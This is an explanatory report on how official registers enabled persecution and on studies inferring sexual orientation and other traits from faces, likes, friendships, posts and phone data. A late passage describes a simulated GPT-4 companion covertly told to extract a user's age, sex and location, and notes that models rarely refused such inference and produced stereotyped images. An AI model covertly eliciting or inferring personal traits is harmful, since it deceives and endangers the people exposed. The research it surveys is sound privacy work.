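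Seltzer took the speed of the reply as a sign that such disclosures were routine. This is weak evidence, because the bureau might have quickly answered a cabinet member's wartime request for data on one city even if such disclosures were not routine. Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, objected more generally that the two researchers treated gaps in the bureau's archives as signs of conspiracy. His objection somewhat weakens the claim that disclosures were routine, but it does not cast doubt on the memos themselves, which Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, called convincing.

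### Ethnicity on Rwandan identity cards

In the 1930s Belgian colonial officials in Rwanda registered people as "Hutu" or "Tutsi", categories that had been much looser before. The registration supported a policy that favoured the Tutsi. In 1959 the officials switched their support to the Hutu but kept the register and its identity cards. The governments that followed independence in 1962 kept both.

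Rwanda's population registration system was still running when extremists in the Hutu-led state began the genocide of the Tutsi in April 1994. Each local office recorded births, deaths, marriages and moves, and sent the capital monthly population counts by ethnicity and yearly lists of residents. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organisers used this information to plan the killings and help carry them out. They add that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail, so this claim is less well supported than the one about the Dutch card indexes.

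Militiamen at roadblocks demanded identity cards from travellers and killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. The cards mattered most at roadblocks because the militiamen and travellers were strangers. In villages, the killers were often neighbours who already knew which families were Tutsi. Removing ethnicity from the cards before 1994 might therefore have helped some people escape along the roads, but it would have done much less for those who stayed at home.

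### Rohingya refugees' data and Myanmar

Since 2016 more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, have fled or been forced from Myanmar into Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them, recording their families, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Each refugee over 12 received a "Smart Card", which gave access to food, health care and other aid.

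Bangladesh then used the data to ask Myanmar's government, which the refugees had fled, whom it would take back. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names with biometric and other data, and that Myanmar reportedly agreed to the return of about 42,000 people. Under UNHCR's own guidelines, staff should not share information on individual cases with a refugee's country of origin.

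Whether the refugees agreed to this is disputed. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of them, and 23 said they had believed the registration was only for aid and a headcount. One noticed after leaving the centre that his English-language receipt had a "yes" in the box for sharing his data with Myanmar, although nobody had asked him. He was one of only three in the group who could read English.

UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) contradicts this. It says that staff counselled refugees in their own languages, asked a separate question about Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice and made clear that refusing would not affect aid. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 people, many of them because they were on Myanmar's list, so its interviews cannot show what happened to hundreds of thousands. Still, UNHCR told the researchers that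 the vast majority had consented but did not say how many had refused. In November 2018, while Rohingya were protesting against the registration, a UNHCR official told Reuters that it was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR says that Reuters left out the context. Refugees who needed the card to get food would have found even a clearly worded question hard to refuse.

Twenty-one refugees told Human Rights Watch that they hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them for return. By June 2021 Bangladesh had forced nobody in the camps to go back, so the documented harm is fear and displacement within Bangladesh. UNHCR had a serious reason for collecting the data, because Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, few have papers, and a verified record of where they lived could one day support their right to return.

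The data has since become available to more officials. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, an undated page that describes steps taken after January 2025, lists several Bangladeshi ministries, the election commission and the telecommunications regulator among the bodies that will get access through a new database. Refugees who object to the processing of their data may lose their registration and therefore their aid. Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it will not pass the data to Myanmar, and UNHCR says such sharing is not intended unless conditions there improve and a refugee makes an informed choice to return.

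### How a lawful record becomes a list

None of these records had to be stolen to be used against the people in them. In Germany, a new government inherited the police files and then broadened the law. An occupier took control of the Dutch register. In the United States, Congress removed the records' protection without a change of government, and in Bangladesh, two governments and a UN agency signed agreements. In Rwanda, the Belgians reversed their policy without changing the identity cards. The people in the records had no say in these decisions, and most could not have withdrawn the information they had given.

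Legal promises of confidentiality are weakest when people need them most. Seltzer and Anderson observe that such laws seem to work well in normal times, but that governments repeal or ignore them in a crisis. *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (2022) quotes the Census Bureau's current promise that answers "cannot be used against you in any way". Americans who filled in the 1940 form had much the same assurance. Statistics for small areas also remain a risk. In the early 2000s the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security already public figures on Arab Americans by postcode.

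The staff who keep the records can't be relied on to prevent misuse either. Lentz and Capt did more than obey. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson studied, statisticians became complicit more out of professional zeal and career opportunism than out of ideology or fear, and several were highly regarded in their field. Private citizens can also misuse official lists. In Sri Lanka in 1983, anti-Tamil rioters apparently used lists drawn from voting and tax records to find their victims' homes and shops.

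The surest protection that does not depend on anyone's loyalty is not to record the identity, and after the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. A survey of a small sample does not give a persecutor a list of a whole minority. One survey kept answers and respondents' identities in separate files and stored the file linking them abroad, out of reach of domestic courts. Health projects that take fingerprints from people at risk of HIV must also decide what to hold and where.

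### Persecution without registers, and redress without records

Persecutors have often found their victims without a register. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units murdered whole Jewish communities soon after arriving, often by ordering people to assemble or relying on local informers. In Belgium, where registration was less thorough than in the Netherlands, only 35 percent of Antwerp's Jews survived. Police in Senegal did not need a register of gay men. Deleting records therefore does not guarantee anyone's safety. Seltzer and Anderson claim that persecutors without the data are likely to be less efficient, and that lives may be saved as a result. That seems right where victims are scattered and hard to recognise, as gay men usually are, but it is much less convincing where everyone in a village knows who belongs to which group.

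The other objection is that without records, nobody can prove what happened. After the liberation, the Dutch government destroyed the registration forms of 1941, and in 1946 it told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" so that they could be destroyed. Croes and Tammes could calculate survival rates only because many towns had kept copies of the lists they had made for the Germans. Prosecutors and researchers have used population data to document killings in Guatemala and Kosovo, and have used it at the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Proof that the perpetrators used registers can also help establish a crime against humanity, because it shows that an attack was organised.

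These are strong reasons to preserve the records of a persecution once it is over, but weaker reasons to record everyone's religion or sexual orientation beforehand. The Dutch lists that Croes used date from the occupation, so he could have done his study even if the pre-war register had never mentioned religion. Counting the dead requires knowing how many people there were before, but district totals or a good sample can supply that number.

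Records do not lead to redress by themselves. German police and courts had ample files on the men they had arrested under Paragraph 175, but the Allies and the new German states refused to recognise homosexual prisoners as victims of the Nazis, a status they needed to claim reparations. Few came forward while the same law, police and judges were still in place, since doing so would have meant identifying themselves again to the authorities that had convicted them.

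### A few cases, chosen because they ended badly

Seltzer and Anderson chose their cases because a catastrophe had happened, and they acknowledge that the cases may not be representative. Many countries have kept population registers for generations without anyone using them for a massacre, and historians have little reason to write about those. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability that a given register will be misused. Seltzer and Anderson also name other episodes that deserve study, and they expect that statisticians played little or no part in many of them.

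Most of the records in these cases concerned ethnicity or religion, which states have often recorded for whole populations. States have seldom recorded everyone's sexual orientation, and the German lists covered only men whom the police already suspected. A hospital's or an app's data on orientation also covers only some people, but it may include many whom the police have never noticed.

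## Experiments that predict sexual orientation from faces

Photographs exist of almost everyone, whereas a hospital file or police list covers only the people entered in it. If software could infer sexual orientation from a face, a passport picture or a photo on a staff web page would be enough to out someone who had never told anybody they were gay, even if they left the question blank on forms.

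In early September 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper online reporting that software could distinguish gay people from straight people by their faces more accurately than humans could. News outlets covered it within days, including MIT Technology Review in *facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017). The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the paper in 2018 under a title that begins *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans*. Critics have since disputed which cues the software used, whether the reported accuracy is reliable, and what it would mean outside a laboratory.

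### What Wang and Kosinski did

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on a US dating website. About half showed people looking for a partner of their own gender, and the researchers labeled these people "gay" based on that stated preference. Everyone in the sample was white, and the study excluded bisexual people.

Wang and Kosinski used a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. The network turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that weighs these numbers to estimate the probability that the person is gay. They fitted separate models for men and women and tested them on pictures they had not used for fitting.

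Given one picture per person, the software scored 81 percent for men and 71 percent for women. With five pictures, it scored 91 and 83 percent. People who judged the same photographs scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the software had learned from thousands of labelled pictures from the same website.

These figures are values of the area under the curve (AUC), not the share of people the software labelled correctly. The AUC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen gay man from the sample than to a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent. The task is easier than it sounds, because each pair contains exactly one gay man and the software only has to put the two in order.

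To label a single person, the software needs a cut-off score above which it counts someone as gay. The AUC alone does not determine how many people the software mislabels. If the scores of gay and straight men form two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 81 percent, a cut-off halfway between the peaks correctly labels about 73 percent of each group.

Wang and Kosinski connected the software's accuracy to the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to male hormones before birth. They averaged the faces the software ranked as most and least likely to be gay, and found that the "gay" male face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair. The "lesbian" face had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the straight woman's. A second network, trained to tell men from women, rated gay men's faces as more female on average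 and lesbians' faces as more male. A model that received only the outline of the face, which people cannot easily change, still scored 75 percent for men and 63 percent for women.

### Make-up, glasses and the angle of the camera

Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, both at Google, and the Princeton psychologist Todorov noticed other differences in the same averaged faces. The straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow and the lesbian did not, and the gay man had glasses. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions to see whether such habits differ between groups.

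In a survey, straight women wore eyeshadow more often than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people and were more likely to like how they looked in them. Eyesight does not explain this, at least among women, since women attracted to women reported vision defects at about the same rate as other women but wore contact lenses less often before the age of 40. Men attracted only to women were 35 percent more likely than other men to have a beard, moustache or goatee, and 75 percent more likely if they were under 31. But men in their forties who were attracted to men had just as much facial hair as straight men. This points to fashion rather than hormones before birth, which Wang and Kosinski had suggested might make gay men's beards sparser.

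The three critics then guessed orientation without any photographs. Given two women, one of them a lesbian, a rule based on eyeshadow alone identified the lesbian 63 percent of the time. Answers to seven questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70 percent, close to the software's 71. Height, a physical trait that does differ slightly between the groups, gave only 51 percent. The comparison is good for women, but the essay has no equivalent test for men, for whom the software scored ten points higher.

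Face shape is harder to explain by grooming. Critics answered that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, while straight women hold the camera higher. The nostrils are more visible in the averaged faces of straight men and lesbians, which fits this explanation. This is a reasonable guess from four blended pictures, but the critics did not measure anyone's camera angle. They did show that the network could be sensitive to facial expression and head angle. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, had trained classifiers on the same network's output that could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92 percent of the time and pick out every face turned to the right.

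### Leuner's repeat with new photographs

In *A Replication Study* (2018), John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from many countries. He found that the method still worked, though the scores differed from the originals. He then trained a model on the faces shrunk to grids of five by five coloured squares, in which no jaw or nose is visible.

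| AUC, in percent | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, human judges | 61 | 54 |
| Original study, one picture | 81 | 71 |
| Replication, one picture | 68 | 77 |
| Replication, positions of facial features only | 62 | 72 |
| Replication, heavily blurred picture | 63 | 72 |

Chance is 50 percent, and the model scored 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women on blurred pictures, compared with 68 and 77 percent on sharp ones. In the blurred pictures, it relied on colour and brightness. The faces of straight women and gay men in the sample were noticeably brighter. Leuner listed possible reasons, including skin, make-up, lighting, photo editing and the way different websites compress pictures.

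Leuner gave too little weight to differences between the websites his pictures came from. Every picture of a straight person came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the pictures of gay people that he downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men only and one for gay women only. If those sites compressed pictures differently, or drew users from different countries, a model could score well partly by telling the websites apart. Wang and Kosinski did not have this problem because they took their photographs from a single site. Leuner's results with blurred pictures therefore show that a model can reach such scores without information about the shape of a face, but not that Wang and Kosinski's model did so.

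Leuner's results also fit poorly with an explanation based on face shape. The outline of the face was among the most useful features in the original study, but in Leuner's it was among the least useful and the eyes did best. The Stanford software did better on men, while his did better on women. Leuner suggested that some of the straight women in his sample were transgender and that this made the women's groups easier to separate, but he did not test this.

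Leuner did test some of the cues that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had named, using photographs they had taken of themselves. Each person had posed twice, changing glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. All three of Leuner's models gave both pictures of each person the same label. This is very little evidence because it comes from only three people, and Leuner noted that the paired pictures had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothing.

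When he selected men's pictures so that equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, the score fell only from 68 to 67 percent. Balancing for glasses gave the same result, but gay and straight men in his sample already wore glasses equally often. Twenty percent of the gay women and 4 percent of the straight women wore glasses, but he had too few pictures of women to run the test. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, but he had already discarded pictures taken from steep angles.

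These tests make it unlikely that beards alone or glasses alone explain the men's scores. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had argued that many small habits add up, and balancing one habit at a time does not test their combined effect. Dawei Wang's later *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), which Kosinski counts as a second replication, also treats the pictures as something people compose to give an impression of themselves.

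### A problem with the original data

In December 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous psychologist's complaint in a blog post, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (Gelman, 2024). According to the complaint, the psychologist's collaborator had tried to reproduce the Stanford results from the data Wang and Kosinski shared. Wang and Kosinski's paper describes randomly removing some users so that the gay and straight groups matched in size and age. The collaborator repeated this step on five million reshuffles of the data. The number of gay men remaining was always between 3,994 and 4,110, but the paper reports 3,947. The gap was larger for lesbians, with at least 3,760 remaining in the reshuffles and 3,441 reported in the paper. After one reshuffle of a later version of the data, the scores also fell below 57 percent.

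The complainants concluded that someone had arranged the data by hand. Gelman was not sure this was the only explanation, and he had not run the code himself. Wang and Kosinski had altered the shared files to protect people's identities, and a comment in their code warned that results might be "minimally different", but a fall from 81 to 57 percent is a much larger change. A mistake in the reanalysis, such as shuffling that separated some faces from their labels, could also produce scores close to chance.

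The complaint is serious enough that the 81 percent figure is weak evidence by itself. Leuner collected his own photographs, so his scores, which were lower for men but higher for women, would not be affected if the original data turned out to be worthless.

### People who are not hiding

Everyone in these samples had told a dating site whom they wanted to meet. Many will have chosen a picture with that in mind, and a gay man who wants other gay men to notice him has reason to send signals they will recognise. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue that "gaydar" was originally a way for gay people to find each other without outsiders noticing. Researchers who treat it as a property of faces measure it without that social context.

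Wang and Kosinski tried to address the worry about dating pictures by testing their model on about 900 Facebook photographs of white men who were looking for a male partner and had liked at least two pages with names such as "Gay and fabulous". In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, they describe the accuracy as comparable to that on the dating pictures. Gelman and colleagues say the model worked less well on the Facebook photographs. In either case, the men tested were not hiding their orientation, since they had liked these pages under their own names.

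The most relevant evidence about people who hide their orientation comes from human judges. In an early study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, people could pick out gay men from Facebook pictures about 58 percent of the time, but only 52 percent of the time when the men's friends had posted the pictures. Other studies found that people did no better than chance on photographs taken under controlled conditions. Software may detect more than people do, so these results don't settle whether it could identify people who are hiding. Neither Leuner nor Wang and Kosinski tested their models on passport photographs or on pictures of people who conceal their orientation, the cases that matter most where being gay is a crime.

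### Pseudoscience or a warning

Two large American LGBTQ organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the study "junk science" when it appeared. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) make this criticism in more detail in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. They treat the study as a modern case of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face, which helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation. They discuss it alongside a system that sorted faces into "normal", "autistic", "drug addicted" and "criminal", with no explanation of where the labels came from, and a lie detector that its makers tested on four people.

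Their central objection is that researchers find a model can predict a trait from pictures, then treat its accuracy as proof that face and trait share a hidden cause. Wang and Kosinski wrote that their findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation", and their preprint claimed strong support for the hormone theory. In their later note they say the study was never about origins, but they also cite the match with the hormone theory as evidence that the classifier reads real facial features. The match cannot support both the theory and the classifier unless one of them is already established, and whether the classifier reads facial features is the point in dispute.

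So the criticism succeeds against the biological claim, but it does much less against the claim that software can sort these photographs better than chance. A model that had learned only about eyeshadow and lighting could still sort them, though its success would not be evidence about hormones. Andrews and colleagues also argue that the harm of such tools comes from their bad science ("Wrong theories generate wrong interventions"). For sexual orientation that is only partly true, because a detector built on a correct theory would be more dangerous to gay people than one built on a false theory.

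Kosinski and Wang defend their study by saying that they built no new tool and wanted to warn people that tools companies and governments already have could expose their sexual orientation. They argue that the numbers ordinary face recognition software produces already contain this information, even if the software never labels anyone gay. They add that if the differences between photos of gay and straight people came entirely from grooming, gay people would not necessarily be safer, since people make many grooming choices without thinking.

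Whether the software responds to fixed features or to presentation matters for protection, though it matters little to a man whose published photograph reveals his orientation. If it responded to fixed features, his only defence would be to keep every picture of his face away from it. If it responds to presentation, a plain identity photograph should reveal less than a selfie, and someone who avoids certain signals in public already has some protection. Either way, publishing fewer pictures helps, since the Stanford scores rose by ten points or more when the software had five pictures of each person. Companies that store faces can also decline to run such analysis, and EU law now prohibits some systems that use biometric data to sort people by sexual orientation.

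Kosinski and Wang doubt that law or technology can guarantee anyone's privacy, and conclude that gay people's safety depends on tolerance and the protection of human rights. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) warn against giving up on legal protection for sensitive data in the belief that AI can infer everything from everything. They list Kosinski and Wang's study among the well-known examples behind that belief, and argue that such results look stronger than they are because developers fit a complicated idea, such as sexual orientation, to whatever data is easy to collect. Dating profiles are a clear example of such data. Their objection doesn't show that the prediction fails on dating profiles, but it is a good reason not to assume that it works on other data.

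### What a positive result would mean in a whole population

About half the people in Wang and Kosinski's photographs were gay. The share is much smaller in the general population, so a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong about a larger share of the people it labels gay.

Suppose a government tests 100,000 people, of whom 5 percent (the base rate) are gay, and the test correctly classifies 80 percent of gay people and 80 percent of straight people. It flags 4,000 of the 5,000 gay people as gay, but it also flags 19,000 of the 95,000 straight people (false positives). Of the 23,000 people flagged, about 17 percent are gay.

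The general rule is short. Let *p* be the base rate, *a* the share of gay people the test gets right and *b* the share of straight people it gets right. Then the probability that a flagged person is gay is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)).

Gelman and colleagues assume that 4 percent of people are gay and that a test is right 90 percent of the time. Only 27 percent of the people it flags would then be gay. For most of the people flagged in the first example to be gay, the test would have to flag fewer than 4,000 of the 95,000 straight people instead of 19,000.

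The example also overstates the software's accuracy. Under the assumption about bell curves above, an AUC of 81 percent corresponds to roughly 73 percent right on each group. At that level the test would flag about 29,300 people, of whom one in eight would be gay. In a sample that was half gay, 80 percent of the people flagged by the first test would be gay, which is why a result from a balanced sample sounds much more alarming than it would be for a city.

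Kosinski and Wang reply that whoever uses the software can move the cut-off. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay and the AUC is 91 percent, as it was with five pictures per man. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay, as would 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top ten. The correction is fair, since an adversary who wants few mistakes can flag few people. But the 91 percent AUC comes from pictures on a dating site, and flagging only the top 30 would miss 47 of the 70 gay men.

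The tool can still harm the people it flags. In the first example, it exposes 4,000 gay people and puts 19,000 straight people at a similar risk from anyone who believes the result. A flagged person is about three and a half times as likely to be gay as someone picked at random. Police could use the results to decide whose phones to search first, and might then find proof on them.

### Models that refuse to guess but will draw a stereotype

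Today, most people who want software to comment on a photograph would ask a general AI model. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two commercial models, from Google and OpenAI, on 1,002 artificial faces. They did not use real faces in the main experiments because the people pictured could not have consented.

Both models consistently refused to say whether the person in a picture was gay or straight, usually explaining that appearance does not reveal this. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Google's model refused 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's 91 percent. Datta and colleagues then asked the models to alter each face so that the person looked gay or straight and belonged to one of four ethnic groups. Google's model did so in all but five of about 8,000 cases. OpenAI's complied with roughly three quarters of the requests, sometimes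 refusing a request and then carrying it out on another try. It refused requests to make a person look gay more often than requests to make a person look straight.

Early trials had added rainbow flags and partners to the pictures, so the instructions ruled these out. Classifiers that Datta and colleagues trained on the altered faces could still tell "gay" pictures from "straight" ones. They sorted 83 to 88 percent of the pictures correctly, depending on the model and the type of classifier. When the researchers randomly split pictures with the same label into two groups, the classifiers did no better than chance, as expected.

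Dawei Wang's study had linked sexual orientation to more vibrant backgrounds in profile pictures, so Datta and colleagues also cropped the pictures to the face alone. The classifiers still got 85 percent right. Expression explained part of the difference. The models had made "gay" faces smile more broadly, and accuracy fell to 72 percent among faces with fairly neutral expressions. Hair carried nearly half of the weight in the classifier's decisions for faces that looked female, against about a quarter for faces that looked male, which fits the stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

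The stereotype also appeared in text. The researchers gave the models the altered pictures, without saying how they had been altered, and asked for a short character sketch of each person. The sketches mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for faces altered to look gay, and sports such as soccer more often for faces altered to look straight. So a model that refuses to name someone's orientation may still describe them according to a stereotype about it.

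The pictures were generated and showed no real gay people, so the classifiers learned to recognise how two companies' models depict gay people. Their scores of 83 to 88 percent cannot be compared with Wang and Kosinski's scores for real men and women. The team also asked the models for faces that looked as if the person did or did not have a criminal record. Classifiers could tell these apart 71 to 87 percent of the time, but few people would conclude from this that a criminal record shows in the face.

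The main tests ran from mid-December 2025 to early January 2026, and an informal repeat through the end of August gave consistent results. Datta and colleagues also ran a small check on 100 photographs of real people. Google's model refused fewer than 3 percent of requests and OpenAI's about 21 percent, so both would usually produce a "gay" version of a real person's picture for anyone who asked, including someone who wanted to mock or accuse that person.

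## Experiments that infer identity from friends, posts and phone contents

People who never post a photo of their face still have friends, and most people online also leave likes, comments and calendar entries. About ten years before the Stanford face study, researchers began testing whether this information reveals sexual orientation, starting with friendships.

### Friends on Facebook

In 2007 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that used a man's Facebook friends to guess whether he was gay. They wrote it for a class on ethics and law online, according to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook*. The online journal First Monday published their article about it in 2009, in *Volume 14, Number 10*.

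The students analysed 4,080 profiles from MIT's Facebook network. According to the statistics blog FlowingData, gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. The program was a logistic regression that relied on the percentage of a man's friends who described themselves as gay. Wang and Kosinski later used the same kind of model on faces.

The program's accuracy is uncertain. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* reports that the students gave it the friendship links of 1,544 men and could not check all of its guesses. They compared some guesses with what they knew about people from sources other than Facebook, and the program seemed quite accurate for men. This is a weak test, because two students know only some of the men on a campus and probably know most about those in their own circle. But it did include men who had not stated their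 orientation, unlike the larger studies that followed.

Hal Abelson, a computer scientist who taught the two students, thought the result undermined privacy policies that promise people control over their data. Metro Weekly's *Outings via Facebook* reprints his remark: "You don't have control over your information".

### Music, television and other likes

Before his work on faces, Michal Kosinski studied Facebook likes with Stillwell and Graepel. Their 2013 paper, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had given a Facebook application access to their profiles. A "like" marks a page or post that a user enjoys, and likes were public by default at the time.

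The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked. For sexual orientation, they reduced the columns to 30 broad patterns of taste and fitted a logistic regression to those patterns. They counted users as gay if their profiles listed an interest only in people of their own gender, which applied to 4.3 percent of the men and 2.4 percent of the women.

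The AUC was 88 percent for men and 75 percent for women. As with the face software, if such a model were applied to a whole population, most of the men it flagged as gay would probably be straight.

Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as one called "Gay Marriage". The model relied more on likes for popular things that were only moderately related to orientation, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. One such like is very weak evidence, but half of the users had at least 68 likes, and many likes that point the same way add up. A gay man who avoids gay content may therefore still be identified.

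The same method scored 82 percent at separating Christians from Muslims and 95 percent at separating Black from white Americans. Kosinski and colleagues also tested how accuracy changed with the number of likes, though only for gender, age and one personality trait. Accuracy rose quickly with the first few likes and more slowly after that. If sexual orientation follows the same pattern, someone with hundreds of likes would gain little privacy by deleting a few.

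### How one person's openness exposes another

People tend to befriend people like themselves, a pattern sociologists call homophily, so a fact about someone's friends is also weak evidence about that person. Even if a man keeps his own profile from revealing that he is gay, he can't control how many of his friends come out.

As a simplified example, suppose that 5 percent of men are gay, that straight men have one openly gay friend online on average and gay men have seven, and that the numbers vary around these averages only by chance. A man with two openly gay friends would then have a less than 1 percent chance of being gay. If three more of his friends came out, the estimate would rise to about 69 percent, even though he had done nothing. Real friendships are much more uneven. A straight man who sings in a gay choir may have dozens of gay friends, so a real guess would be far less certain.

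Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tested whether a program could infer people's sexual orientation from their connections on Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. They used public pages saved by the Internet Archive, which included 3.4 million readable profiles from the site's first 20 million accounts, mostly in the United States. About a million of these users had stated which gender they were interested in. The researchers hid the answers of a random share of them and trained the program on the rest. The program then guessed the hidden answers from the ages, genders, relationships and stated interests of each user's friends, friends of friends and people one step further away.

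The guesses improved as more users disclosed their interests and as the network grew, and they were better for people with large, homogeneous circles. Lesbians made up about 2 percent of the group. At best, 60 percent of the women the program labelled as lesbian were lesbian, and it found only 2 to 4 percent of all the lesbians. The program did better on gay men, as the Facebook models had.

The sexual orientation labels are doubtful because Friendster let people tick several interests. Sarigol and colleagues classed 6.5 percent of all profiles as bisexual men but only 1.9 percent as gay men, and some of the men classed as bisexual had probably ticked every box.

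The researchers also studied people who had no account. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the team could pick an earlier point and treat everyone who joined later as an outsider. A site learns about outsiders when members upload their phone's address book, and it can keep this information in a "shadow profile". Guesses about outsiders also became easier as the network grew and members disclosed more.

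Sarigol and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that any company builds such profiles of sexual orientation. In 2013, however, a bug revealed that Facebook had been collecting its users' phone numbers and email addresses from other people's contact lists. Facebook said this did not breach privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily, but the people in their contact lists had not agreed to it.

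For years, few studies tried to infer sexual orientation from digital traces. A systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found only seven such articles, compared with 157 on guessing people's age. It reports an AUC of around 80 percent for the studies that used friends' data.

### Language models that read posts

Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of profiles with known traits to train their model. A language model can infer such traits without that training data because it has already learned from a vast amount of text how people in different places and situations write.

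Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They read the comments and recorded what they could infer about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of residence and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the human readers' answer on its first guess 85.5 percent of the time, and within its first three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. It did best on sex (98 percent) and worst on income (63 percent).

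The clues can be small. In one of the paper's invented examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction, and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

The Reddit users never confirmed any of the answers, so the 85 percent measures agreement with careful human readers. Staab and colleagues also counted only the 1,066 answers, out of a possible 4,160, that they were fairly sure of. For the other three quarters, the comments may have revealed little or nothing, so the figure is not the chance that a model can find out a given fact about a given user. The cost is more worrying, because GPT-4 needed about a hundredth of the money and less than a hundredth of the time that the human readers did. Paying people to read the comments of a million strangers would be too expensive, but a model could do it cheaply.

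Staab and colleagues did not test sexual orientation, and later studies have left it out too. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave web-browsing models only usernames on X (formerly Twitter). The models guessed the age, gender, social class and politics of 1,384 survey participants with moderate to high accuracy. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained much simpler classifiers on Reddit comments to predict gender, country, age and personality type. The classifiers did better on all four than always guessing the most common answer, and gender was the easiest to predict.

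The tests did not score sexual orientation, so the 85 percent figure doesn't apply to it. The missing score isn't reassuring, though, because GPT-4 correctly inferred the writer's sex in 98 percent of the labelled cases and relationship status in 92 percent. Once a model has inferred that a writer is a man, a passing mention of his husband reveals his sexual orientation. The tests don't show how often a model could infer orientation if the writer never mentioned a partner.

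The models rarely refused. In the 2023 tests, Google's models refused 10.7 percent of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent, and OpenAI's and Meta's refused none. Commercial image models usually refuse to guess from a face whether someone is gay, so a commercial model might well refuse to guess this from someone's writing. But it may be less likely to refuse questions about age or location, which don't look dangerous, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer will face few refusals.

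A chatbot could also elicit personal details by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One played a friendly companion with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence, and the other played a user instructed not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations, the companion got 59 percent of the answers right. A simulated user may be easier or harder to fool than a person, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that the approach worked.

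### What 465 phones revealed

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, used AI to make guesses about people from data on their own phones, then asked them whether the guesses were right. They recruited 465 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants installed an app and let it access their contacts, calendar, photos and location, permissions that social media apps commonly request. On iPhones, the app also read their reminders.

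The app sent up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, ten photos and the phone's current location to a university computing cluster. Two open models made by Meta searched this material for sensitive facts, and the system then selected the five guesses per person that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. This took less than three minutes on average. Participants rated each guess, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

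| Participants' rating | Share of guesses, in percent |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8 |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7 |
| Neither | 3.6 |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1 |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8 |

Radway and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound because a large company has more data and far more computing power. That is plausible, but the study's design could also have made the figures too high. Each participant saw only five guesses, which the system picked partly because they seemed likely to be right, and the guesses it discarded may have been worse.

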